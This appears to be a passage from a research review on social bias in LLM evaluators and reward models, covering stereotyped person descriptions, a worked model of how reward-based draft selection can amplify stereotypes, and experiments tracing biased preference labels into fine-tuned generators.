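When models described a person who would accept the text, they often chose a dominant group. They named men in 55% of cases for texts against women, and White people in 55% for texts against Black people. Sometimes they named the group under attack. For texts against Muslims, 44% of the descriptions said the person was Muslim. When describing a person who rejected a text against disabled people, Llama 3.3 70B chose a non-disabled person more often than a disabled one.

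Models also gave more attributes for texts about Mexicans and immigrants than for texts about Muslims, LGBTQ+ people or disabled people.

An important weakness of the score is that it counts detail as well as bias. A model that describes someone as an American, middle-class, adult man scores four times as high as one that writes only "man", though both made the same guess about gender. The researchers also prompted the models to identify and describe a person, which may have encouraged guessing. When they added reminders in two more places that the models could answer "Unknown", scores generally fell, substantially so in the GPT models. But scores stayed above zero in most models and rose in two, so the wording explains only part of the result.

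The groups a model names are therefore better evidence of a stereotype than the number of attributes it gives. But the experiment does not test whether these assumptions affect a model's verdicts in an audit. A model could assume that only women object to a sexist joke and still label the joke correctly. Comparing each model's second-order bias with its errors in labelling biased text would show whether the two are related. Mothilal and colleagues also acknowledge that describing a person is a form of text generation, so the task does not cleanly separate evaluator bias from generator bias.

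### How selection can amplify a stereotype

In one common training method, a model writes several drafts for each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer trains the first model on the highest-scoring drafts. If the reward model gives stereotyped drafts even slightly higher scores, stereotypes will be more common in the training data than in the full set of drafts.

Let s be the share of drafts with a stereotype, and let p be the probability that the reward model picks the stereotyped draft when only one of two drafts has a stereotype. Both drafts are stereotyped with probability s², and exactly one is with probability 2s(1 − s). The share among the selected drafts is

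s′ = s² + 2s(1 − s)p

Suppose half of the drafts are stereotyped and p is 0.6. Then s′ is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 55%. If the trained model writes stereotypes at that rate and the developer repeats the procedure, the share rises to about 60%. After ten rounds it would be about 89%.

A value of 0.6 is plausible for gender. Ghazaryan and Dönmez's log-odds imply that the five leading reward models they examined closely preferred the gender stereotype in 52% to 67% of pairs. But those pairs contain single sentences from a test set. Real drafts also differ in accuracy, style and length, which may affect the reward model's scores more. If those differences decide 80% of the mixed pairs regardless of the stereotype, p falls to 0.52, and one round raises the share from 50% to only 51%.

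Long-run growth in the share of stereotyped outputs also depends on how the reward model's preference is spread across prompts. The calculation assumes a 60% chance of picking the stereotype on every prompt. If the reward model instead always picks the stereotype on 60% of prompts and always avoids it on the other 40%, the first round still gives 55%. But if the model being trained learns each prompt separately, the second round gives 59% and the share can never exceed 60%. A tester who knows only the overall preference cannot tell these cases apart.

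Reinforcement learning can have a stronger effect than choosing between two drafts. In the ideal case described earlier, a reward difference of d between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by exp(d/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If a stereotyped story always scores 0.4 points above its counterpart and the two start out equally likely, the stereotyped one becomes 60% likely when β is 1 and 98% likely when β is 0.1.

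### Evidence from trained models

Few experiments have measured how a reward model's social bias affects the model it trains. The closest is *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026), which deliberately added gender bias to preference data and followed it through training.

In their task, a model chooses between two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to recommend to a person. Only the person's name and pronouns reveal their gender. When a label favoured the recommendation that went against the stereotype, the researchers reversed the label with probability q. They trained reward models on the altered data, used them to pick the best draft for each prompt, and fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on the selected drafts.

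As q increased, the model trained with ordinary reward models recommended stereotypical jobs substantially more often. It also recommended more stereotypical films, although the biased labels concerned only jobs. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B gave similar results. This is good evidence that bias can pass from preference data through a reward model into a generator, because the researchers varied only the bias in the labels.

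The researchers also tested a reward model that can learn less from the labels. It adds up weighted scores for each draft on 89 criteria, taken from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. One criterion measures whether the answer would change if the person belonged to another group, but not which group benefits. The reward model can therefore use this criterion to penalise unequal treatment but not to reward stereotypes. With this reward model, the share of stereotypical recommendations hardly changed as q increased. It could still learn some bias if another criterion happened to correlate with the stereotype.

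The researchers created the bias themselves, so the experiment does not show how much bias ordinary reward models add. It also used a single round of selection from a fixed set of drafts, so it did not test whether bias grows over repeated rounds or under reinforcement learning.

Other studies examine bias in preference training without isolating the reward model's contribution. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024) looks for bias against gender minorities in chatbots' text, preference data and implicit rewards. *Aligning to What?* (2025) compares biases about personal traits and employment before and after preference training. Preference training changed Llama 3's associations less when the model had first learned from example answers. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the reward model's effect from the effects of the prompts, the drafts and the fine-tuning itself.

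#### Amplification without an evaluator

Bias can also grow during training when no model scores the text. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) trained language models repeatedly on synthetic text and measured how much less predictable text about women was than text about men in the same profession. Over the five rounds after the first, the gap grew from 0.42 to 0.49 for chiropractors but shrank from 0.018 to almost zero for architects.

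In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) found a similar drift without any training. One model generated an image of a person, another described it, and the first generated a new image from the description. As this loop repeated, the people in the images tended to look younger. When the topic was an emotion, they also tended to look female more often.

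An experiment on biased rewards needs a control group trained on randomly chosen drafts. Suppose the share of stereotyped stories rises from 50% to 58% with the reward model and from 50% to 54% with random selection. Then only about half of the increase comes from the reward model's choices. A third group could use the same reward model, corrected for its gender gap, to test whether that half comes from the gap or from another preference, such as one for familiar text. Repeating the training for several rounds would show whether the effect levels off.

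*Reward Model Perspectives* recommends testing a reward model for social bias in its intended application before using it in preference training. A test on minimal pairs may not be enough, since the translation estimators' score gaps poorly predicted the gender of the translations they selected. Developers also need to measure bias in the trained model's text. If they use a judge for this, it should not share the reward model's preferences, because a judge with the same preferences might give high scores to stereotypes the generator learned from the reward model.
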